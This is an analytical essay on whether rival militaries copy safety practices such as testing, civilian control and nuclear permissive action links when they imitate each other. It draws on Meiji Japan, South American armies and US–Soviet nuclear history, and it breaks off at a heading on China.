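# Do Rivals Copy Safety Practices When They Imitate Each Other's Military AI Programs?

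## What militaries copy from one another, and how to tell whether a safeguard came along

Military emulation is the deliberate imitation by one armed force of another's weapons, organisation or doctrine (the official teaching on how to fight). It is old and common. Navies copied each other's battleships before the First World War, air forces copied each other's jets during the Cold War, and armies now study how their rivals use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones and plan operations. Political scientists and sociologists have good theories of why this happens and which weapons spread, but those theories barely cover safeguards, meaning any devices, procedures, institutions or rules that exist to prevent accidents, unauthorised use or loss of human control.

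The two most important safeguards for military AI are test and evaluation, and human control. Test and evaluation means checking, before and after a system enters service, that it works as intended under realistic conditions. Human control requires that people make, or can override, decisions to use force, though states define it differently. A country that imitates a rival's AI programme may adopt these safeguards too, or it may copy only the hardware.

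States may well copy safeguards along with weapons, since nobody wants a weapon that kills its own crew, and a state that copies a drone presumably wants the version that works. But a safeguard can slow a weapon down, as when an officer must approve each shot. It can also be secret, because a government that explained exactly how its fail-safes worked would be helping an enemy to defeat them. And often an outsider can't see it at all. A photograph of a drone on a runway shows the wings and missiles, but not the two years of trials behind it or the person who can call off a strike.

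### Copying what wins

Realists explain what states do by their need to survive in a world with no government above them. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard realist account of copying. Innovation is hard and may fail, so a state under threat does better to copy what has already worked for another. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, restates the argument and adds that whenever a great power goes to war, other states watch for new methods and for clues about how to compete. Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) develops Waltz's remarks into a full theory of why states imitate each other's military systems, in which the pressure to imitate comes from the structure of international competition.

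On this account, militaries copy a safeguard if it helps them win. A trial can help by revealing, for example, that a missile's seeker fails in heavy rain, so a serious rival should want trials of its own for purely selfish reasons. Rivals have less reason to copy a rule that a person must confirm every target, because the rule slows the force that follows it, while much of the benefit goes to civilians, or to both sides if it keeps a crisis from escalating.

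A useful safeguard may also fail to spread because foreign militaries can't easily observe its success. They can see which weapons destroyed what in a war, but when a safeguard prevents an accident, there is no event for a military attaché to report.

Realism also predicts more copying than there has been. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that states do not always emulate the leading powers promptly or uniformly. He uses domestic differences to explain why, particularly how well a government can extract resources from its own society. He also notes that a vulnerable state can respond to a rival's practices with its own innovation. Moreover, battlefield results alone do not always show which practice a government should copy. France, Prussia and Britain all moved towards citizen armies and away from mercenaries, even though small professional armies that included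 mercenaries had also been winning wars.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more practical explanation of the uneven spread. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that a state adopting an innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Together these make up the state's adoption capacity. States that can't afford an innovation look for alternatives such as alliances, and fewer armies take up an innovation if it would force them to reorganise.

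Horowitz was writing about major innovations, but the same reasoning also predicts which safeguards will be easier to adopt. A coded lock costs little compared with the weapon it sits in and requires few people to change their habits. An independent test office needs staff, test ranges, data, and generals who accept that an outsider can delay their favourite programme. A state could easily have the capacity to adopt an AI weapon but not the office that would test it.

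In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying a leading military's weapons is no longer cheap or quick. Much writing on rising powers assumes an "advantage of backwardness", in which the latecomer closes the gap quickly by free-riding on the leader's research. The Gillis argue that weapons have grown exponentially more complex since the second industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century, and that this more than offsets the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

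China could draw on huge inflows of foreign investment, unprecedented trade, and extensive industrial and cyber espionage, as Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*. These should have made copying easier, but China could not take tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. In a modern weapons project, this knowledge is spread across thousands of people. A stolen design may be out of date, leave out production steps, or contain instructions that make no sense to someone who wasn't there when the designers settled on them.

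The gaps matter because small errors can be fatal. Mauro Gilli's examples in the same interview include impurities in a turbine blade's casting, a coding error in flight-control software, and slightly wrong diameters in an engine's cooling holes. Even a perfect part can corrode early because of the metal next to it. He said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines over the previous decade, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests and its engineers had not worked out why. He was speaking in early 2019, so his account shouldn't be taken as a description of Chinese engines today, but the general point still holds. The brothers' essay in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

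In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, the Gillis describe years of exhausting tests and refinement as part of what it takes to make such an aircraft. If they are right, a country imitating a complex weapon can't skip testing, because the weapon won't work without it. It can't steal the testing either, because a blueprint shows the final shape of a part but not the earlier shapes that cracked. The imitator has to train its own engineers, build its own test stands and learn from its own failures. It may end up with a test system that looks a lot like the rival's despite having copied little of it.

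A second difficulty is spreading the knowledge within a country once it has arrived. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) separates a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread an innovation widely at home, and uses "diffusion deficit" for a state that is strong at the first and weak at the second. Safeguards could have a similar gap if one elite institute tests AI systems as well as anyone in the world but the units that field them do no such testing.

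Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh criticized the Gilli thesis in the journal that had published it (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were harder to build than people thought and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. Cheap drones were then used in enormous numbers in the war in Ukraine, which counts against that part of the thesis. The argument seems to hold for jet engines and stealth aircraft but to be much weaker for simple weapons, where a buyer can accept a high failure rate and launch more. This is bad for testing, because the weapons that spread most easily also require the least of it from whoever copies them.

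### Copying what looks right

Sociologists start from the observation that organisations in the same line of work often grow alike, even when the shared features do nothing obvious for their performance. They call this isomorphism. The classic statement is *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of a 1983 article), which describes the paradox that rational managers make their organisations increasingly similar while trying to change them. It identifies three processes behind this, and armed forces provide examples of all three.

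Coercive isomorphism happens when an organisation changes under pressure from somebody it depends on. A small army that wants to fight alongside its NATO allies has to match their procedures and ammunition, whatever it thinks of them. Mimetic isomorphism happens when an organisation doesn't know what will work and copies one that seems successful. Japan after 1868 is the textbook case. Time's *How Japan Turned West* describes how the new government hired foreign experts, had the French train its conscripts, ordered warships from British yards and sent its seamen to the Royal Navy to train as officers. Normative isomorphism comes from professional standards that people learn in the same schools and carry from job to job. Japan is an example of this too, since many of the officers it had sent abroad to study came home and taught in its new military schools.

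*Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) names similar channels for the spread of military technologies and ideas: the demonstration effect of a state that innovates, and cross-border social networks. It also finds that countries differ in what they adopt.

Between rivals, most of these channels are weak. Neither side can order the other to adopt a test procedure, and their officers seldom attend the same staff colleges or sit on the same technical committees. Rivals therefore have to imitate from a distance, copying what they can see. An American ally may learn how a test office works by posting an officer there for two years, whereas a rival has only the organisation chart and the published directive to work from.

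Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and rules because outsiders expect them to. Having the expected structure brings legitimacy, which brings money and protection from blame. But the structure often interferes with daily work. Dropping it would look negligent and following it would slow the organisation down, so the organisation keeps it on paper and works as before. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

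"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" uses safety as one of its examples. Once safety has become a recognised public concern, the paper argues, organisations need safety rules, departments and programmes, and a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. The paper also says that in a decoupled organisation, where the formal structure doesn't match the actual work, "inspection and evaluation are ceremonialized". A real inspection might expose the mismatch, so managers have a motive to keep inspections rare or gentle. Outside overseers often go along with this because taking credentials at face value is less trouble than checking them.

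Not every organisation decouples its formal structure from its actual work. Meyer and Rowan place organisations along a scale. At one end are producers whose output customers can judge, such as car makers, which have to keep structure and work close together. At the other are bodies such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise. An army in a long war would be close to the car maker, because fighting the enemy tests its performance. In peacetime it would be much closer to the school. An office that exists to prevent rare accidents would be closer still, because years without an accident could reflect either good work or luck. Safeguards should therefore be more prone to decoupling than weapons are.

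Meyer and Rowan do not treat decoupling as fraud. Staff in a decoupled organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things run, sometimes by breaking the formal rules. A rule that exists only on paper can therefore coexist with careful practice that nobody has written down, which makes it hard to judge a foreign army from its documents.

The arms trade suggests that armed forces sometimes copy one another for the sake of appearances. *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) looks to status to explain why states regularly import major weapons they don't need for security at home or abroad. *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?*, an article on what arms transfers signal, argues that many transfers do not follow the logic of the balance of power. Sociologists have argued since the early 1990s that governments buy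 advanced weapons partly because such weapons have come to symbolize modernity and sovereignty, as a flag or a national airline does. Political scientists have made a similar case about some decisions to build nuclear bombs.

Militaries copy vocabulary even more easily. Meyer and Rowan consider the spread of approved vocabulary a very important part of how organizations become alike. In *Sources of military change*, Morgan-Owen, Fox and Gould examine a recent British example. "Multi-domain" thinking, a phrase the US Army had earlier popularized, is now prominent in British doctrine, which presents it as a means of unprecedented reform. Their article sets out to assess whether these claims are justified.

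Beckert (2010) observes that this school has concentrated on how institutions become alike and much less on how they diverge. A researcher who looks for resemblance will tend to find it, and may attribute it to imitation too quickly.

### What the two accounts predict

Realism predicts that a state will copy the safeguards that help it win and neglect the rest. Reliability testing should therefore spread, at least for complex weapons, but checks that mainly impose restraint should not. The sociological account predicts that states will copy what an audience can see, such as published principles, a named office or a sentence about human responsibility, possibly without changing their practices at all.

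The realist and legitimacy accounts both give little reason to expect that a rival will copy a burdensome restraint in working order when outsiders can't see it. But they explain different cases. If a state secretly adopts a rival's safety procedure and follows it, legitimacy can't be the motive because there is no audience, so the case favors the realist account. Realism does little to explain why a state would set up an AI ethics board that no commander has asked for and that changes no decision.

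Realism is hard to test if "helps to win" can mean nearly anything. A ruler who fears a coup gains from locks on his own missiles, and a government that fears accidental war gains from slower weapons. If every safeguard that spreads counts as useful after the fact, the theory predicts nothing. It is better to test the narrower reading, that a safeguard helps to win only if it improves the force's performance against its rival.

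### Four kinds of safeguard, five outcomes

Writers on military innovation, including Petrelli (2020) in a paper on the F-35 fighter, distinguish hardware (the technology) from software (organisation and tactics). Some safeguards are hardware and others are software, and how a safeguard spreads from one military to another depends a lot on which it is.

A built-in device is part of the weapon. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Whoever captures or buys the weapon also gets the device, and must then decide whether to reproduce it. A procedure is a sequence of steps that people follow, such as a checklist before launch or a second person's confirmation of a target. It may be written in a manual, but much of it is habit, and captured hardware reveals little about it. An institution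 is a standing body with its own authority, such as a test office that reports to someone other than the programme's manager, or a board that investigates accidents. Its name is much easier to copy than its authority. A declared rule is a public statement of what a force will or won't do, such as a pledge that humans will stay in control of certain weapons. Anyone can read it and quickly issue a similar one.

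When a state imitates a rival's programme, any of five things can happen to the safeguard.

| Outcome | What the imitating state did | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in working order | It took over the safeguard, and the safeguard does its job | The safeguard has stopped or delayed something, such as a weapon that failed its trials and stayed out of service |
| Copied in form only | It took over the name, office or wording and left practice unchanged | The office has no power to refuse, or exemptions swallow the rule |
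| Left out | It took the weapon or organisation and never took up the safeguard | The copy is in service with nothing equivalent in place |
| Removed | It received the safeguard along with the weapon and took it out | A comparison of the original with the copy shows a deletion |
| Arrived at independently | It developed a similar safeguard without drawing on the rival's | The safeguard has its own history: local accidents, local designs, an earlier date |

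Leaving a safeguard out and removing it can produce identical weapons, so telling them apart requires knowing what the imitator had access to. An engineer who strips a safety mechanism from a captured weapon has chosen to remove it, while an army that buys drones like its rival's but never learns how the rival tests them may not have made any choice about testing. Evidence that a military developed a safeguard independently shows only where the safeguard came from, since a home-grown test office can be as ineffective as a copied one.

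### Copying or independent invention

The hardest part is showing that copying took place. Two states that face the same danger may reach the same solution independently. Any government with nuclear weapons has reason to worry about a rogue officer, and an army that uses software to recognise vehicles will find that it makes mistakes in fog and eventually want someone to check for them. Anthropologists have known this difficulty since the 1880s as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected that customs shared by several peoples might be a single custom that had spread, and so might not count as separate evidence. With safeguards, the worry is usually the opposite, that what looks like spread may be several separate inventions.

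Timing can help show whether a state copied a rival's safeguard. Copying is the more likely explanation if the second state adopted its safeguard soon after the first state's became known and had not had an accident of its own. It is less likely if the second state's version came first or directly followed a disaster at home. But timing is weak evidence by itself, because rivals tend to get a new technology, and run into its problems, at about the same time.

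Documents are better evidence, because translated manuals, reports from study missions, intelligence assessments and engineers' memoirs can show whether the imitator knew of the rival's safeguard and meant to reproduce it. But these papers tend to be classified for decades, and only some survive. A state that is proud of its inventiveness also has little reason to publish records of what it borrowed.

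The most convincing evidence of copying is a shared detail that serves no purpose. Two militaries can independently arrive at a feature that physics or common sense would force on any designer, so sharing it proves nothing. An arbitrary threshold, an unusual sequence of steps or a peculiar division of work between offices is hard to explain except by contact. Shared terminology can also be evidence. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discuss whether humans should be "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms come from American debates, so their use is good evidence that PLA writers read the Americans closely, but it doesn't show how Chinese units operate drones.

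Some cases fall between copying and independent development. A state may learn only that its rival has a certain kind of safeguard, and then design its own from scratch. It makes sense to count this as copying if news of the rival's safeguard prompted the work, and as independent development if the work was already under way. Both sides may also have borrowed from a third party, such as civil aviation, in which case neither copied the other, however similar their safeguards are.

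Secrecy makes "left out" the easiest verdict to reach by mistake. Outsiders rarely miss a declared rule, because it is meant to be public, but a working procedure inside a closed military may leave no trace that a foreigner could find. A verdict of "left out" needs some positive evidence, such as an accident that the safeguard would have prevented, a complaint from the force's own officers, or a captured weapon that somebody has taken apart.

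## The Prussian general staff in Japan and South America

In 1870–71, Prussia and its German allies defeated France, whose army much of the world had admired. Over the next few decades, governments as far apart as Japan's and Chile's set out to learn how they had won. They were most interested in the general staff, a permanent body of officers who spend peacetime planning the next war. Prussia had had one since the early nineteenth century. It chose staff officers for proven ability rather than wealth or connections, trained them at a war academy, and had them draw up and revise mobilisation plans. The soldiers were conscripts who served a short term and then spent years in the reserve.

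The staff also had ways to test a plan before using it in war. In a war game, two teams moved pieces over a map while an umpire decided what happened when they met, using dice and casualty tables or his own judgement. On a staff ride, a senior officer took his juniors over actual terrain, set them a problem and made them defend their answers on the spot. Both ended in a critique, where the director went through everyone's mistakes. These exercises were the period's nearest equivalent to test and evaluation, though they tested plans rather than weapons.

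War games had limits. A game might show that a corps would reach a river two days late, but the players were soldiers and didn't usually ask whether crossing the river would bring another country into the war. The players could also share a mistaken belief. Brahm García (2001) points out in *El Ejército chileno y la industrialización de la guerra, 1885-1930* that better firearms had given defenders a clear tactical advantage, yet the great powers entered the First World War convinced that attack was the stronger form of fighting.

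A second safeguard, political control over when and how the army fought, was much weaker in Prussia. The king commanded the army himself, and parliament had little say in operations. When Chancellor Bismarck and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, quarrelled over the siege of Paris in 1870, the king had to settle it. The arrangement depended on the monarch being willing to choose between his generals and his ministers.

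### Japan's independent staff

A month after the French army fell to the Prussians, the Japanese government announced that it had chosen the French model, according to *Imitation Game* (Laksmana, 2019), a study of how Japan and Indonesia imitated Western armies. The government had inherited French-style troops from the shogun, more Japanese knew French than German, and Prussia had no interest in sending instructors. One official argued that switching because of a single defeat would make Japan "a laughing stock among the nations".

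The change came after the Satsuma rebellion of 1877, an uprising of former samurai under Saigō Takamori. The government won, but the fighting exposed gaps in its army's French training. Officers trained by the French admitted that they had drilled small units and neglected brigades, transport, stores and the care of the wounded. Katsura Tarō, an officer who had studied in Germany, came home in 1878 and proposed an independent general staff. Laksmana attributes the turn to Germany mainly to the growing power of Katsura's faction inside the army. Laksmana agrees with another scholar that the usual explanation, that Japan switched because Prussia had beaten France, is a "pleasant fiction".

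On 5 December 1878 the council of state, then Japan's governing body, abolished the staff bureau inside the army ministry and created a general staff that answered directly to the emperor. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Uniforms during the Boshin War and Meiji era*, the chief of staff advised the emperor and could issue operational orders in his name without going through the army minister. Later that month Yamagata Aritomo, the first chief, added a separate inspectorate whose three regional heads also reported directly to the emperor.

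The reformers meant this independence as a safeguard. In August 1878 about 200 men of the Imperial Guard's artillery had mutinied, killed their commander and shelled the finance minister's residence. Many of the enlisted men were active in a campaign for democratic rights. Japan's leaders also wanted to prevent another Saigō, someone who held both military and civilian office and might use one to seize the other. Placing the army under the emperor was supposed to take it out of politics. It also helped Yamagata and his allies keep the senior posts.

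Less than three years later, generals involved the throne in a political dispute. In September 1881 four of them, including two of the regional inspectors, petitioned the emperor to reverse the government's cheap sale of state assets in Hokkaidō. The emperor cancelled the sale the next month, after wide public protest, and the generals stayed on active duty. Yamagata responded in January 1882 with an imperial rescript ordering soldiers to keep out of politics.

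Jakob Meckel, the Prussian officer most closely associated with Japan's army, arrived only in 1885, so he had no part in the decision of 1878. His job was to teach at the war college, which had opened in 1882 with three Japanese instructors and a course that, by Laksmana's account, covered tactics but ignored organisation and logistics. The army had 49 staff officers at the time. Meckel was a veteran of Prussia's wars with Austria and France, had written manuals on war gaming, and was known as a practical teacher. Before he left in 1888, he advised on a reorganisation that accompanied the army's move from fixed garrisons to mobile divisions.

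Japan mostly copied a model that already lacked a safeguard, rather than dropping one itself. Prussia had no strong cabinet control of military operations for Japan to leave out, and Germany's own system failed badly in the First World War, when generals came to dominate the chancellor. But Japan did formally go further than Prussia. The Prussian chief of staff gained a formal peacetime right to report to the monarch without the war minister only in 1883, five years after his Japanese counterpart. Japan's emperor, unlike a Prussian king, also usually approved what his advisers had already agreed, so nobody reliably acted as the arbiter that the design required.

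Japan also gave up a check of its own, since the old staff bureau had reported to a minister. The historian Ernst Presseisen argued that the army remained under unified civilian control as long as French influence lasted. This somewhat overstates civilian control, because soldiers held many of the civilian posts at the time.

The consequences grew over the following decades. The constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and officers read this as barring the cabinet from military decisions. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted limits on warships in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the naval general staff led the opposition, and critics accused his cabinet of infringing the emperor's authority. A gunman shot him that November. In September 1931, Japanese army officers in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began to conquer the region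 without the cabinet's approval.

By then the general staff could not control the army either. Orbach's *Curse on this country* calls the Japanese army one of the most disobedient in the world, with officers who staged coups and assassinations and launched operations against the orders of both the government and the general staff. The Asian Review of Books review quotes Orbach tracing the army's independence to the prerogative of supreme command, "an imported Prussian construct".

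The prerogative was not solely to blame. *Gold-Eating Monsters*, Orbach's chapter on the subject, observes that after 1945 it became a bogeyman for every disaster since the early Meiji period (from 1868). The same rule was in force during the wars with China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, when Japan's leaders coordinated policy and strategy fairly well. They probably managed this because Yamagata and the other founders of the regime had influence on both sides of the divide and settled disputes among themselves. This safeguard was unwritten, and it disappeared as they died.

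### Chile, Argentina and Brazil

Resende-Santos tests his theory of emulation on the armies of Chile, Argentina and Brazil. He identifies what distinguished the German and French systems, chiefly conscription and the organisation of the general staff, and then looks for those features in the three armies. This is difficult because the two systems had much in common by the 1880s. Prussia had borrowed heavily from Napoleon after its defeats of 1806, and France had borrowed from Prussia after 1870. Resende-Santos worries less about whether the copies were faithful, because the South Americans hired French and German officers to direct the work. He seems too relaxed about this, since a foreign instructor is good evidence of contact with the model, but his pupils may return to their old habits when he is not there.

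The order of events supports Resende-Santos's view that rivalry drove the copying. Chile took territory from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–84), which left both countries resentful, and it also feared war with Argentina. Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) quotes a review by Andrew Kirkendall, who credits Resende-Santos with noticing that the winners had learned from victory itself how much their armies needed reform. Chile hired a German mission under Captain Emil Körner in 1885 and remade its military, a change Resende-Santos calls "root and branch".

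Argentina was far richer, yet for a decade it relied on its old army, and Resende-Santos says the reasons were not financial. By 1896 its war minister was warning that the country could no longer improvise armies. A German mission followed in 1899. Chile introduced compulsory military service in 1900 and Argentina in 1901. Peru, which wanted its lost land back, had hired French instructors.

Brazil was the slowest, even though its first two presidents were military men who knew how inadequate the army was. Civilians distrusted the army, and the state governments were strong enough to obstruct compulsory service. Some state militias were better trained and armed than the federal troops. A large French mission arrived only in 1920. In Horowitz's terms, Brazil had too little adoption capacity, for political more than financial reasons.

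The three countries copied some parts more than others. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, a chapter on why rebellions became rarer, compares the average size of each country's forces with a score that is higher the more military appointments depended on merit.

| Country | Personnel, 1870–1899 | Personnel, 1900–1929 | Merit score, 1870–1899 | Merit score, 1900–1929 |
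|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 9,400 | 24,900 | 1.59 | 2.92 |
| Argentina | 11,600 | 29,000 | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| Brazil | 28,300 | 38,100 | 2.73 | 2.73 |

All three forces grew, but only Chile's merit score changed. The chapter advises caution with these scores, and Argentina's looks odd because in 1893 its war ministry reported that only 30 of about 1,400 army officers had graduated from a military academy or received advanced training. The general pattern is still plausible, since a government can buy rifles and call up recruits within a few years, while promotion on merit threatens the officers who rose without it.

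In *Moderating Diffusion*, Grauer (2015) argues that the less visible parts lagged because an army needed a lot of information about things outsiders couldn't observe in order to fight in the German way. Powerful officers who disliked the reform could restrict the contacts who provided that information. Grauer tests this explanation on the same three countries but calls the test provisional.

### How Prussian were the copies?

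Historians disagree most about Chile. Resende-Santos treats it as a country that successfully imported the German system wholesale. But according to the bookseller Powell's summary of *The Grand Illusion*, William Sater and Holger Herwig argue that Chile adopted only the most superficial aspects of the German military ethos and ended up with a large but ineffective army, because German institutions did not suit the country. They describe badly fed and equipped troops, and German trainers who sought to profit from weapons sales and land deals.

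Nunn (2004), in *Peace and War in Latin America*, reviews several of these histories and takes a middle position. He accepts that spiked helmets and goose-stepping did not turn Chileans into Germans, but he takes seriously Enrique Brahm's finding that Chilean officers were making real plans for a war with Argentina. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Resende-Santos looked for German laws, schools and staff organisation, which Chile plainly had, while Sater and Herwig asked whether the army could fight.

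The realist account is strongest in explaining timing and scale. The states with the most to fear from each other armed first and fastest, provided they had the export revenue to fund it, and a conscription law in one country prompted one in a neighboring country.

Threat explains much less about which model a state chose. Peru took French teachers while its enemy Chile took German ones, and Argentina took Germans even though many Argentines distrusted Germany for its ties to Chile. Prestige and the supply of willing instructors mattered more. Chile later sent missions to Colombia and Ecuador, Peru's northern rivals, whose armies therefore learned the German model secondhand. These missions served Chilean foreign policy and, according to Nunn, helped German arms exports. The uniforms and parade drill are the clearest cases of imitation for appearance, since they did nothing to stop an Argentine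 or Chilean invasion.

### Political control and the testing of plans

In South America, as in Japan, the new armies became harder for civilians to control. In the review that Far Outliers quotes, Kirkendall calls weaker civilian authority a long-term result of civilian governments' own reforms. According to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, major revolts led by people outside the state fell from 22 per decade in 1830–1899 to nine in 1900–1929, but revolts from inside it, mostly coups, did not decline significantly. Officers intervened in Chilean politics in 1924 and 1925, and in 1930 José Félix Uriburu, a German-trained Argentine general, overthrew his country's elected president.

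Prussian methods made armies more capable and more confident without adding any civilian check. Japan and South America therefore copied the model without political control of the army, which the model itself largely lacked. Armies did not need Prussian methods to seize power, since Brazil's army had overthrown the emperor in 1889, long before the French mission came.

Japan seems to have successfully copied the practice of testing plans, at least for battles. Officers who learned the new methods were promoted. Laksmana finds that roughly half of 684 Meiji generals and admirals had some background in Western studies, and that this background predicted who retired at the highest ranks. The army they ran then beat China and Russia.

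Chile and Argentina probably copied only the form of the Prussian general staff. Both had staffs and Chile had war plans, but Nunn judges that neither country could have sustained a long war between 1890 and 1914. Honest war games should have exposed that weakness. Perhaps some did, since officers across the region became convinced that civilian politicians were holding them back.

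## Locks and safety devices for nuclear weapons

The locks and sensors that prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations have had to spread without direct teaching by foreign experts. Prussia let Japan and Chile hire its officers as teachers, but no government lends its bomb designers to a rival. The United States led in developing these devices and sometimes wanted its enemies to have them, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet colonel would have killed Americans however good the American locks were.

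### How the locks and sensors work

A nuclear weapon detonates when its electronics charge up and fire a set of detonators, which set off high explosive around the nuclear material. A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts this sequence early, with a switch that blocks the arming signal until the crew enters the correct code through a controller connected to the weapon. A higher headquarters can hold the code and release it only with an order to fire, so soldiers can guard a weapon, move it and load it onto an aircraft without being able to use it.

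An environmental sensing device prevents a warhead from arming in the wrong circumstances. The warhead of an intercontinental missile accelerates hard at launch, goes into free fall, then decelerates violently as it re-enters the atmosphere. The device measures these forces and lets the warhead arm only if they come in the right order, which they would not if the warhead fell off a lorry. Some American weapons had such sensors but no permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that guards against unauthorized use. Designers also make some parts of the arming circuit tough and others fragile, so that a fire destroys something the weapon needs before it can break the lock.

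The first American locks were crude. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to fit them to all the nuclear weapons the United States had sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. In an attached memo, his science adviser Jerome Wiesner proposed an electromechanical switch, opened by a preset number, for most bombs and longer-range missiles. A mechanical combination lock would cover the arming-plug socket on bombs that couldn't easily take the switch. The plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would go into safes that destroyed their contents if someone forced them open. Wiesner proposed no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon, because nobody had worked out where to put one. He expected the work to cost about $23 million and to take until August 1964.

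Wiesner listed four things a lock might do. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political demand for American control, prevent troops from firing without orders in a crisis or a battle, or make the weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought the available hardware would stop a deranged individual and deter disobedient troops, but could not reliably stop a captor who had time to work around it. How strictly the lock limited use also depended on who was allowed to hold the number that opened it, and Wiesner pointed out that commanders could give that number to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the earlier state of readiness.

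Strategic Air Command may have exploited that weakness. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that it feared the codes for its Minuteman missiles would not arrive in time, so it set them to eight zeros. Until 1977, he said, crews confirmed the zeros as part of their launch checklists. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not fully contradict Blair's account. If Blair was right, decoupling occurred in the country that invented the device.

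Later PALs are much more complex than early ones. An early Category A lock was an electromechanical switch for ballistic missiles, with a four-digit code that the crew entered from a portable box. A Category F lock sits deep inside the weapon, takes a twelve-digit code, and disables the weapon after a series of wrong attempts. It also includes an emergency stop and lets authorised users set the size of the explosion. An engineer could understand the Category A switch from a paragraph of description, but to reproduce a Category F lock they would need to know which components it interrupts and how the warhead behaves when someone tampers with it. Explaining this means discussing the warhead's design.

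The Americans themselves took decades to fit PALs throughout their arsenal. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had none, and the Navy did not finish installing PALs until 1996 or 1997.

### Ding's argument about sharing

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States helped some rivals with devices like these and refused others, though it stood to gain each time from making the rival's arsenal safer. He uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases, which he selected by the complexity of the safeguard and the strength of technical contact between the two countries' specialists.

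Ding argues that a rival can copy a simple safeguard after learning of it from a speech or an article, because its engineers can build their own coded switch once they know that one exists and roughly what it does. A complex safeguard is integrated with the weapon's design, so the recipient also needs tacit knowledge, and the conversations that pass it on are dangerous for both sides. An American or foreign engineer may reveal how his own country's warheads work or how to defeat their locks, and the foreign engineer also has to worry that the American help contains a trap. Specialists who have worked together for years know what they can safely discuss and have some reason to believe each other. Without that history, Ding expects the exchange to fail even if both governments want it to succeed.

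| Case | Safeguard | Technical contact | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple: early locks and the two-man rule | Weak | The idea, in public and through scientists |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex: modern PALs | Weak | No PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex: modern PALs | Weak | Basic equipment and training, but no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex: warhead safety and monitoring | Strong | Joint technical work |

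Ding's four cases can't fully separate the effect of a safeguard's complexity from the effect of the period, because the only simple safeguard is also the oldest, and the United States shared it before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) existed. Ding is also explaining what the United States was willing to share. We would need separate evidence to show that a rival then installed the safeguard, and did so because of what it had learned from the Americans.

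### The Soviet Union

The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to know about PALs within months of ordering them. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan, hoping that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. The subject also came up at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially. A film explained the two-man rule, under which nobody may handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. None of this required American engineers to show Soviet engineers the inside of a warhead.

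The American side of this history is well documented, but the claim that Soviet engineers built locks in response is inferred from a few sources rather than based on a Soviet order that mentions the American device. Soviet leaders also hardly needed McNaughton's speech to recognize the risk. During the Cuban missile crisis, two months before he spoke, Soviet commanders in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear warheads, and little apart from orders from Moscow stopped them from using the weapons. Soviet submarines near the island also carried nuclear torpedoes.

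The Soviets kept warheads away from ordinary officers from the start. Special units held them apart from the forces that would fire them, and from the late 1950s these units came under the 12th Main Directorate, a separate body in the defence ministry. Pavel Podvig and Javier Serrat describe a similar system in *Lock Them Up* (2017), in which the directorate controls the storage sites for Russia's shorter-range warheads. Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) rated Soviet protection against unauthorised launch as stricter than American protection. This suggests that the Soviet system was not mainly an imitation of the American one.

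By the end of the Cold War, Soviet weapons had locks that worked. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not launch it because Moscow controlled the codes. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each superpower had promised to maintain and improve its "existing" arrangements against unauthorised use, so both claimed to have some by then. Neither fact shows where the Soviets got the idea of the coded lock. McNaughton's speech may have prompted the Soviet work, sped it up or made no difference.

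### China

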